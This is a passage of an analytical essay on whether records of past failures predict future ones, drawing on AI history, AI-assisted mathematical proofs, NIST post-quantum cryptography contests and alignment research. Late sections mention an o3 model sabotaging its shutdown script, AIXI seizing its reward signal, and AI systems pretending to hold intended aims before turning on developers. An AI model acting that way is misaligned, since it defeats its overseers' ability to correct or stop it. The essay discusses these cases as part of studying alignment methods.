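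Ten failures shift the weights only slightly. All three models fit the record fairly well, yet the probability they give the next proposal ranges from 2% to 10%, so even a perfect count of past failures would leave most of the disagreement. Evidence that several of the proposals failed for the same reason would shift the weights much further, towards the obstacle model.

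## How the argument has performed in the history of AI and mathematics

Several times in the history of AI, advisers on research funding concluded from past disappointments that more would follow. Decades have passed, so we can check whether they were right. Mathematicians have made similar judgements about famous open problems, and in 2026 AI tested several of those judgements within a few months.

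### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English with a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. The US government had spent about $20 million on the problem by 1966, when the National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published its report. *Language and Machines* found that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine without human editing, and saw no immediate prospect of it. The committee also found that the government already had enough translators, and warned against trying to meet a "nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

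The committee wanted the government to keep paying for basic research on language and for tools to help human translators. Funders acted mainly on the negative half of its advice, and American support for machine translation largely stopped for more than a decade. A few projects survived, and in 1970 the US Air Force began using Systran for rough translations that people could skim or correct. Around 1990, IBM researchers trained translation programs on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Google launched a translation service of this kind in 2006 and moved it to neural networks in 2016.

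The committee was therefore right about the next ten years. It made no forecast for the next fifty, so funders who treated its report as a verdict on the whole idea concluded more than the evidence supported.

The best argument for pessimism about machine translation did not depend on the record of failed attempts. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, asked how a program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. "Pen" must mean a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel argued that a program could work this out only if somebody gave it an encyclopaedia's worth of facts, which he thought was absurd. He was right that good translation needs such knowledge and that the programs of 1960 couldn't get it, but he didn't foresee that later programs would pick it up from enormous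 quantities of text.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he concluded that researchers had delivered far less than they had promised in the 1950s and 1960s. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each step has ten billion sequences to examine after ten steps, so a method that solves toy problems can be useless on real ones. He most harshly criticized attempts to build general-purpose robots.

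The Council cut its support, and serious AI research continued at only a few British universities. John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth project, replied that Lighthill had missed his target, though he conceded that AI research had serious deficiencies. Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million national computing effort that included AI. Nobody had refuted Lighthill by then, and the British government was reacting to a large project in Japan.

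Lighthill had identified a real obstacle, but people found ways round it after about two decades in chess and four in Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 partly through speed, examining as many as 200 million positions a second. Go has too many possible moves for that approach, so AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016, used neural networks to decide which moves were worth considering.

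### Perceptrons and the neglect of neural networks

The perceptron was an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s. It multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added up the results, and output "yes" if the total passed a threshold. Rosenblatt made large claims for it, which newspapers exaggerated.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that machines with a single layer of adjustable weights have severe limits. The simplest case has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine must answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. With weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, it has to satisfy all of these conditions:

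- 0 ≤ *t*, so that it answers no when both inputs are 0;
- *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*, so that it answers yes when only one input is 1;
- *a* + *b* ≤ *t*, so that it answers no when both are 1.

A perceptron with two inputs and no hidden layer can't compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one input is on. The weights *a* and *b* would each have to exceed the threshold *t*, so that either input alone turns the output on, and *t* couldn't be negative, because the output must be off when both inputs are off. But then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the output is wrongly on when both inputs are on. Minsky and Papert proved harder results of the same sort, including that a perceptron can't tell whether a figure is in one piece if each of its feature detectors covers only a small part of the image.

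Everyone in the field knew that adding a second layer removes the problem with two inputs, but nobody had a good way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement was that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and they called testing this judgement an important research problem. Their guess was wrong, though the book's proof about single-layer machines still holds.

The historian and sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He found the usual story, that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) ended neural network research overnight, too simple. Several groups had run into trouble and moved to other work before the book appeared, while symbolic AI was attracting the money and students. Some researchers, including Stephen Grossberg in the United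 States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, continued working on neural networks afterward. In Olazaran's account, researchers came to treat the case against neural networks as settled, although Minsky and Papert had not settled it, and this suited those competing for the same funds with other approaches.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which trains a network's layers by passing the error backwards through them, could produce useful internal features. Others had found versions of the method earlier. By the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten cheques, but many researchers had again lost interest and preferred methods with neater mathematics that needed less data.

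This second period of neglect ended in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The right label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network was recognisably a descendant of the ones Yann LeCun had trained to read digits in the 1990s. It had about 60 million adjustable weights, a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known network, and it learned from 1.2 million images on two graphics cards made for video games. It was mostly the same idea with more computing power, though it also used some new training techniques.

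### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The expert systems boom is a contrasting case. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to choose the components for each customer's computer, and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that reasoned by logic using many processors at once. The United States answered with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on goals that included a self-driving military vehicle.

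Some AI researchers saw trouble coming. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" by imagining a worst case five years ahead. The Pentagon's vehicles and the Fifth Generation would fail, the start-ups would collapse, and nobody could raise money for anything called AI. McDermott and his colleagues had lived through the cuts of the 1970s, and they thought expectations again far exceeded results.

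Most of this happened roughly on schedule. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the Pentagon cut back its vehicle project, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after spending around $400 million. It had built working parallel machines, but few people wanted them, and the ministry offered the software for free.

| Judgement | After about ten years | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
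| ALPAC, 1966: no useful machine translation in prospect | Largely right | Overtaken |
| Lighthill, 1973: AI's promised breakthroughs were not coming | Right | Overtaken |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: many-layered networks would be "sterile" | Seemed right | Wrong |
| McDermott, 1984: the boom might end in collapse | Right | Still right about expert systems |

Pessimists had an excellent record over ten years but a poor one over fifty. But people remember these reports because AI later succeeded. A committee that correctly rejected a hopeless idea in 1966 would be much harder to find today, so the right-hand column probably makes pessimists look worse than they were.

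### When a change cancels old failures

Growing computing power helped to end the expert systems boom, because cheap ordinary computers overtook the specialised machines, but it later made neural networks practical. A general claim that "conditions have changed" is therefore of little use. The relevant question is whether the old attempts would have failed even if the idea behind them was sound.

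Suppose somebody in 1970 gives neural networks a 50% chance of being a sound approach, then watches one fail. Assume that an unsound approach always fails. If a sound approach would have failed 95% of the time on the computers of 1970, then by Bayes' rule the probability falls only to 49%. If a sound approach would have failed just 20% of the time, the probability falls to 17%. In the first case, twenty more failures on the same computers would add little evidence, because slow machines are the likely cause of all of them.

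Some people suspected at the time that slow computers were holding AI back. Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, argued in a 1976 essay that a shortage of computing power was distorting the whole field. Computers were also visibly getting faster and cheaper at a fairly steady rate. But nobody knew how much computing power would be enough, and a forecaster in 1976 who expected success after a hundredfold increase would have been disappointed by the early 1990s.

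Supporters of other ideas made the same claim about scale and were wrong. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by writing down what everybody knows, one fact at a time. He believed that expert systems were brittle because they contained too little knowledge, and that enough facts would fix this. His staff entered facts for decades without a breakthrough like the one in 2012. In 1990 an outsider would have had trouble telling from the record alone which of the two approaches only needed to be bigger.

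By about 2010 there was better evidence that conditions had changed. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland took plain backpropagation, by then more than twenty years old, and ran it on graphics cards with larger networks and many distorted copies of the training images. They got the best result yet on a standard test of handwritten digit recognition. Because they kept the old method and changed the resources, their experiment was close to a direct test of whether a lack of resources had been the problem. So people could have known about the change roughly two years before the rest of the field noticed, but probably not twenty years before.

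### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis had a longer record of failure than anything in AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, after what he called some fleeting, vain attempts at a proof. It concerns the inputs at which the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, these inputs all lie on a single "critical line". If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

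In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. *Anthropic挑战黎曼猜想失败，但意外刷新一项数学纪录* (Zhang Jing, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the model tried about 650 ideas and all of them failed. Sumner encouraged it to try again. It then spent a day and a half directing some 60 copies of itself and proved instead that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The best earlier figure was 41.6%. Mathematicians had passed one third in 1974 and two fifths in 1989, and the last point or two took them more than thirty years.

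Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) cautioned that the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That was reasonable, because even a proof that 99% of the zeros are on the critical line would leave room for exceptions. Scientific American published Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* on August 12, and the headline stopped being accurate exactly 100 days later.

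On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. False proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, which would normally have been a good reason to wait before accepting this one. But the next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The maintainers had confirmed that the code stated the real hypothesis and that several independently written checkers accepted it. After that, a century and a half of failed attempts had no bearing on whether this proof was right.

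Hardly anybody had expected a solution so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize each, by the end of the year. An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so the solution doesn't show that the forecasters were careless.

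Laplace's rule did worse. Applied to a problem's age, as Sempere did with his 206 conjectures, it gives the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being settled in 2026. It gives about 2% for VP versus VNP, a question from 1979 that AI also settled in November, and 4% for the Unique Games Conjecture, a 2002 claim about the difficulty of even approximately solving certain problems, which AI proved too. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them being settled in one year would be about one in 200,000. That number is small partly because the problems were picked after they were settled, but the main error is assuming independence, since capable AI arrived for all three at once.

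Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford made public a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI and had shown it months earlier to other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it holds up, the hypothesis would soon have been proved by older methods anyway, and AI mainly affected the timing.

### VP versus VNP

Three days later Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released its own within hours. The question is a simpler relative of P versus NP, and it concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables both have many more terms, but they still differ only in that some of the determinant's terms have minus signs. There are quick ways to calculate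 the determinant of a large table, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is no quick way to calculate the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with *n* rows, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

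2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c* > 0. A "quick" method is one whose steps grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, which is the same as 2^(3 × log *n*). Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually overtakes any fixed multiple of log *n*, no quick method exists.

For more than two decades, the best-known plan for proving something like this was Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory, which uses advanced algebraic geometry. The new proofs don't use it. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, points out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both finish with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book", which builds an object that differs from every item on a list. He thinks diagonalization also lets them avoid the natural proofs barrier. A critic who judged the next attempt by the slow progress of Mulmuley's programme, instead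 of checking it against the known barriers, would have used the wrong record.

### Will P versus NP be next?

Aaronson and Fortnow have both spent their careers on these questions, but they drew opposite conclusions from the same month's events. On November 25, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". On December 3, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow repeated his long-held prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

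Aaronson was moved by a result about multiplying tables of numbers. The obvious method takes about *n*³ operations, and researchers had been finding faster ones since 1969. Many of them expected the exponent to eventually reach 2. OpenAI's models proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4. This required not only a faster method but also a proof that no method can do better, which is a kind of proof the field has always lacked. Aaronson says he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. If an obstacle was blocking all proofs of this kind, part of it has been removed.

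Fortnow's reply is about what kind of obstacle remains. VP versus VNP concerns methods that only add and multiply, while P versus NP concerns everything a computer can do, including reading and acting on the individual digits of a number. The gap between the two can be very large. One can quickly test whether an algebraic formula ever gives an answer other than zero by trying random numbers, but finding out whether a logical formula can ever be true is, as far as anybody knows, extremely slow. Fortnow thinks there is no good approach to the full problem, and compares using language models on it to asking many cavemen to get to the Moon.

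The multiplication result also concerns addition and multiplication, so Fortnow's objection applies to Aaronson's best evidence too. Two other experts cited in Zhang Jiaxin's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) are also cautious. Varun Kanade of Oxford says that P versus NP will still need new methods. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the new proofs go far beyond what mathematicians could do before, but he is unsure how widely their tools apply.

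Fortnow's confidence is still hard to justify from the record. The problem has been open for 55 years, and Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 25/80, or 31%, chance that somebody settles it in the next 25. His case must rest on the technical argument, and technical arguments about what AI can't yet do have held up poorly. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from checking his proofs and didn't imagine it would be finding them within five years. A reader called Patrick objected under the December post that if AI can soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, being sure that it will fail amounts to being sure that people would have failed for centuries. Patrick's example is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. It once looked hopeless because a proof has to rule out every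 possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it.

Aaronson therefore has the better argument about the pace of change, and Fortnow has the better argument about this particular problem. The probability of a proof in the next few years seems well above what the record suggests, but well short of certainty. Another year without a proof would not be strong support for Fortnow. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), asks whether ten years of failure by AI would show that known techniques can't solve a problem, and answers "probably not", partly because AI companies might stop trying.

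### A failed search for something better

Computer scientists also argue from past failures when they assume that certain problems have no fast solution, largely because clever people have looked for one and failed. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that one couldn't be completely confident of the stronger assumptions of this kind, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. His prediction held for ten years, until in October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any method for solving logical formulas must be.

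Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when this happened, and raised it to 96% after the VP result. These changes are small for such surprising results, but he had other reasons for believing P ≠ NP, and the failed assumption was a much stronger claim. The episode should weaken a belief more if its only support is that nobody had yet found a counterexample.

### What people could have seen coming

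The trend in mathematics was visible well before November. In January 2025 a speaker at the largest American mathematics conference warned on a slide that proofs are open to the same techniques as chess. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) takes its title from that slide. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids. In October it released hundreds of results at once.

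There was also a sign specific to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians knew that the zeros lie in a strip extending a distance of 1/2 on either side of the critical line, but in more than a century nobody had narrowed the strip by any fixed amount. By October AI had cut the distance to 3/8. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner guest asked him, the evening before Alpöge's announcement, whether a proof was still several years away. He pointed to the October result and said not to be sure of such things anymore.

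These signs justified giving the old failures much less weight, but they didn't show which problem would be solved next or when. Gasarch's forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture are fairly typical of how experts did. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he thought it would take another ten or twenty years, but the proof came within months.

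Nobody could have known beforehand that an old technique would settle VP versus VNP and that the most elaborate programme for it would go unused. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need new mathematics or an unsuspected link between existing areas. He may be right, but people have only begun to read the 17 million lines, so they can't yet say what the earlier attempts lacked.

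Supporters of an old alignment method can make the same appeal to changed conditions, and an experiment like Cireșan's could test it. Iterated amplification, for example, stalled when the assistants available were simple programs and weak language models. Someone could run the same scheme with current models and see whether its answers to questions too hard for one assistant improve as the assistants do. If they do, the earlier disappointing results are better evidence of the limits of the assistants available in 2018 than of a flaw in amplification.

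But more capable AI gives alignment researchers a more capable system to align as well as better tools. Digit recognition and mathematics don't have this difficulty. Handwritten digits were no harder to read in 2010 than in 1990, and the Riemann hypothesis was the same statement in 2026 as in 1859.

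## Cryptography: a field that counts its failed proposals

Cryptographers also work on a problem that better tools can make harder, because their opponents get the same tools. A code has to resist clever attackers for decades, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet. But cryptographers publish their designs, attack one another's designs and record the results, so they have a list of failed proposals that anyone can check.

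In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designs for encryption and digital signatures that could resist attack by quantum computers. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most of the signature methods now in use. NIST accepted 69 entries the following year and posted them online so that people could try to break them.

### What became of 69 designs

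Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, tracked all 69 until November 2023.

| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, the ones NIST selected for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, the ones NIST left out | 20 | 2 | 10% |

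Attackers broke 21 designs during round one and 12 afterwards, for a total of 33, although one sentence in the paper gives the round-one count as 20.

NIST had required in advance that breaking an entry be at least as hard as finding the key of AES-128, a widely used cipher with about 3 × 10^38 possible keys. Bernstein counted a design as broken if published work showed that its smallest proposed version fell short of this standard. He judged the original 2017 versions, not later repairs, and counted a design as unbroken whenever the evidence was unclear. The true failure rate could therefore be much higher, as he warns repeatedly.

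Bernstein lists a demonstrated attack for 19 of the 33 broken designs. In *OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2018), for example, Matthieu Lequesne posted a script that recovered the secret from the entry Edon-K within a minute. The other 14 are classed as broken based on estimates of how much computation an attack would need. A few are close calls, but reclassifying one or two designs would hardly change the result.

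Bernstein chose this pool because NIST had drawn up the list before anybody knew which entries would fail, so he couldn't pick cases to suit a conclusion, as Laudan could with his discarded theories. He left out the later rounds because they contained few designs and attackers had had little time to work on them. In 2022 NIST kept an entry called SIKE for round four, and two teams independently broke it a few weeks later. Any selection that excludes every broken design has no known failures when it is made, and new alignment proposals have a clean record for the same reason.

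### Surviving attacks and winning selection

All 36 designs that were still unbroken in 2023 had survived round one, as had 12 of the 33 that attackers eventually broke. The likelihood ratio for surviving round one is therefore 1 / (12/33), or 2.75. By Bayes' rule, survival raises the odds that a design is sound from 36:33 to 3:1, or the probability from 52% to 75%. Surviving a year of public attack was good evidence of soundness, though a quarter of the survivors were later broken.

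On this record, selection by NIST was, by contrast, weak evidence against a design. NIST chose 18 of the 36 sound survivors and 10 of the 12 that later failed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.83, or 0.6. Learning that NIST had chosen a design therefore lowers the odds that it was sound from 3:1 to 1.8:1, or from 75% to 64%.

This odd result could be luck. A blind choice of 28 designs out of 48 would have included seven of the 12 failures on average, and NIST's included ten. Bernstein puts the probability of this happening by chance below 1%. But his calculation also factors in the probability that the total number of failures would fall between 10 and 12, which has nothing to do with how NIST chose. The more usual test, Fisher's exact test, takes the 12 failures as given and puts the probability that a blind choice would include at least ten of them at about 4%.

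Even 4% overstates the evidence, because the designs didn't fail independently. One attack broke four of NIST's ten failed designs and another broke two closely related ones, so the ten failures came from about six attacks. If each of those two groups counts as a single design, NIST's failure rate is 6 out of 24. Choosing at random would do at least that badly 9% to 19% of the time, depending on how one groups the two failures that NIST left out. The data therefore don't show that the experts chose worse than chance, but they also give no sign that the experts chose better, even though NIST had called security its most important criterion.

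The high overall failure rate doesn't have this weakness. If each design had a 10% chance of failing, the probability of 33 or more failures out of 69 would be about one in 740 trillion, and no reasonable grouping would make the record consistent with a 10% failure rate.

Bernstein suggests two explanations for the difference, if it is real. NIST may have favoured fast designs, and fast designs may be less secure. Or NIST's choice may have attracted attackers, so that the designs it left out look safer only because fewer people have studied them. If attackers later broke six more of those 20, the failure rate for all 48 survivors would be 38%, slightly above the rate for NIST's selection. Something similar probably affects the alignment record. RLHF has the longest list of known flaws of the six proposals scored earlier, but it is also the most widely used and studied.

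Bernstein isn't neutral. He helped design several of the entries and has sued NIST for documents about the competition. But he attached his data and code to the paper, so readers can check his count.

### Extrapolating from a bad record

Someone who accepts the track-record argument would go further and reject new designs because similar ones failed. Bernstein gives the example of public-key systems that use mathematics in which the order of operations matters. Several have been proposed, and he says they have a "terrible track record". He asks how likely a new one is to be secure, and then how much his use of that phrase has biased the answer.

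He thinks extrapolation can protect people from designs that nobody has broken yet but can also scare them away from sound ones, and that the balance depends on the rule used. Rejecting all 69 entries because about half would fail would have meant rejecting Kyber and Dilithium, which NIST later standardized as ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both are still in use. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that an AI model has found a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind them, but that the standards remain secure.

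Bernstein proposes testing such rules by writing one down, applying it to the designs available on some past date, and comparing the designs it rejects with those attackers had broken several years later. Nobody has done this for alignment, and it would be hard to do well with so few scored proposals. But anyone who says "methods of this type always fail" could at least define the type precisely enough for others to apply the rule without asking its author.

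He also mentions a model that can't be tested in this way. In 2021 the cryptographer Daniel Brown proposed treating every system as breakable, with the chance that someone has found the break rising towards 100% over time. Any broken system then confirms the model, and no unbroken one can refute it, because its break may not have been found yet. Some pessimists about alignment reason the same way, treating each refuted proposal as proof of their view and each surviving one as a failure that hasn't happened yet.

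### HAWK

NIST opened another competition in 2022, for digital signatures only. People submitted 50 designs, and NIST accepted 40 for the first round and 14 for the second. It kept nine for the third in May 2026, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). One was HAWK, a fast scheme with small signatures, from a team that included Léo Ducas of Leiden University. NIST said HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed more study, in a passage that John Preuß Mattsson quotes in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on the competition's mailing list.

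On July 28 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK. One of its researchers, who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, had developed the attack with the Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000. The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists eight remaining candidates.

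No one was using HAWK, and the versions meant for real use are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that was its main attraction. Ducas says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. So someone might well have found the weakness soon without AI.

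Still, it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Surviving attacks is evidence of strength only against attackers about as capable as the ones who tried, and in 2026 the attackers suddenly became more capable. A change in conditions can therefore invalidate a good record as well as a bad one. Even if people have failed to defeat an alignment method for several years, a more capable model might find a flaw they missed.

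Cryptographers scrutinize claimed breaks as they do designs. In June 2026 four researchers conjectured a much more damaging attack on HAWK. It depended on four mathematical assumptions that they called "very plausible" but hadn't tested. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes spending about two days with AI models turning the idea into a program. On a toy version, a key step worked in 17 of 2,467 trials. When he doubled the size, it worked in none of 51, and he traced the trouble to one of the four assumptions. Ten days after the claim appeared, he published a paper showing that the attack was much slower than its inventors had thought. Anyone counting every alleged flaw would have recorded HAWK as broken in June for a reason that turned out to be wrong.

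### "Show me what you've broken"

Cryptographers had learned to distrust new designs long before NIST's competitions. Phil Zimmermann, who created the email encryption program PGP, invented a cipher in college that he thought even intelligence agencies couldn't crack. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a homework exercise.

The security expert Bruce Schneier drew a general rule from cases like this: "Anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break" (quoted in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*). Designers who want others to trust their judgement should therefore first show which systems they have broken. Only years of analysis by good cryptographers can establish that a design is strong. NIST's competitions work on this principle. In December 2025 the NIST mathematician Yi-Kai Liu reminded people on the mailing list that NIST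 still wanted them to attack the candidates and check the proofs for errors (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

The rule makes sense as a point about evidence, even if it may sound like gatekeeping. Suppose a design has an even chance of containing a serious flaw, and its inventor has looked for one without success. If he is a beginner who would notice 5% of such flaws, his failure to find one has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, and the chance that the design is sound rises from 50% to 51%. If he has broken many systems and would notice 60% of such flaws, the ratio is 1/0.4 and the chance rises to 71%. The two inventors may be equally sincere and have worked equally hard, but other people can tell them apart by their records of breaking systems.

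Yudkowsky applied this rule to alignment in the same article on Arbital, a reference site he helped found. He argues that most good-faith bridge designs by competent engineers work but most new ciphers don't, because a bridge needs only one design that stands up, while a cipher has to withstand every attack its opponents can think of. In his view, alignment researchers should likewise presume that each new idea, including their own, is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack.

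One of his reasons is the track-record argument. Most earlier attempts have not been complete solutions, he says, and "by induction, the same is likely to hold true of the next case". He also argues that a powerful AI system will search for unexpected ways to satisfy its goal, much as a codebreaker searches for weaknesses, and that nobody has built a smarter-than-human AI before.

Despite the presumption against new proposals, Yudkowsky wants researchers to ask how each one breaks, find out what it really does, and keep whatever is useful. This is the weak form of the argument, and it requires more careful reading of proposals. He also applies Schneier's test to people, saying that anyone who claims expertise in AI safety should have a record of finding flaws in proposed solutions, preferably flaws that others can verify and not just debate.

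His model case is AIXI, a mathematical design by Marcus Hutter for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent to behave well. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal from its programmers. Because Hutter had specified AIXI completely, people could check that the design implies this. Most alignment proposals are much less exact, so their inventors can reply that they meant something else.

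### Where the comparison holds

Schneier's point applies well to alignment. Inventors of alignment methods are no better placed than inventors of ciphers to see what they have missed, and hostile review by other people should count for more than the inventors' confidence. In earlier alignment research, for example, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found the weakness in debate by having people try it, and ARC's reviewers found a counterexample to every entry in their contest.

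Breaking an alignment method is much harder to define than breaking a cryptosystem. NIST fixed its threshold for a break before anyone submitted a design. People still disagreed about borderline cases, for instance over how to count the cost of computer memory, but these disputes affected few of Bernstein's classifications. Alignment researchers have no such threshold, so people can still disagree about whether RLHF succeeded.

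Proposals are also easier to test in cryptography. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), Matthew Green points out that a full break is very easy to verify, since anybody can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Subtler results take longer to check. In the same project as the HAWK attack, Claude took a week to speed up an attack on a weakened version of AES, and Anthropic says two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in the result. Cryptographers and alignment researchers can both test small versions of a proposal. A cipher with a short key is a reasonable guide to the same cipher with a longer one, but a weak model may be a poor guide to a much more capable one.

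Critics of Yudkowsky's comparison argue that, for this reason, many supposed breaks in alignment wouldn't count in computer security, where people get credit for a flaw once they demonstrate it. They add that warnings are easy to make, and that if someone lists twenty ways a system could fail and two happen, people remember the two. One critic describes a toy experiment in which part of a system developed a goal of its own during training. The effect disappeared when someone tried a more realistic version, but by the critic's account far fewer people heard about that.

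This complaint has weakened as researchers have demonstrated more failures, such as the o3 model's sabotage of its shutdown script. But it still applies to many of the gravest predicted failures, such as a model that behaves well for years and then turns on its developers.

Cryptographers handle undemonstrated flaws by using one standard to count failures and another to decide what to use. Bernstein counts a design as broken only when the evidence is clear. But NIST wouldn't standardise a design just because nobody had broken it, and HAWK's team withdrew a scheme whose full-size versions attackers still can't break. If alignment researchers did the same, they wouldn't count a flaw that had been argued for but not shown as a failure, but they could still treat it as a good reason not to rely on the method. Some of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics comes from using one standard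 to decide both whether a method has failed and whether to rely on it.

Alignment may also differ from cryptography in having no opponent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article distinguishes two worries. One is that developers tell a system to maximise something and dislike the result. The other is that training produces a system with different aims, which then works against the developers. The commenter accepts that it is sensible to assume a system will be very good at maximising, but thinks the article never shows why the second worry resembles facing a codebreaker. Yudkowsky replies that a system with different aims may deliberately pretend to have the intended ones, so checking it calls for the same suspicion.

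Another comment, under Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, questions the norm even within cryptography. For ciphers, "we couldn't break it" is usually the best result available, but the commenter thinks people can say much more in most other areas, including the rest of cryptography. For example, they can sometimes prove that breaking a system would require solving a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. If alignment researchers could prove similar results, a method's history of surviving attacks would matter less. The 2025 theorem about debate is a step in that direction, though its conditions may not hold for real models.

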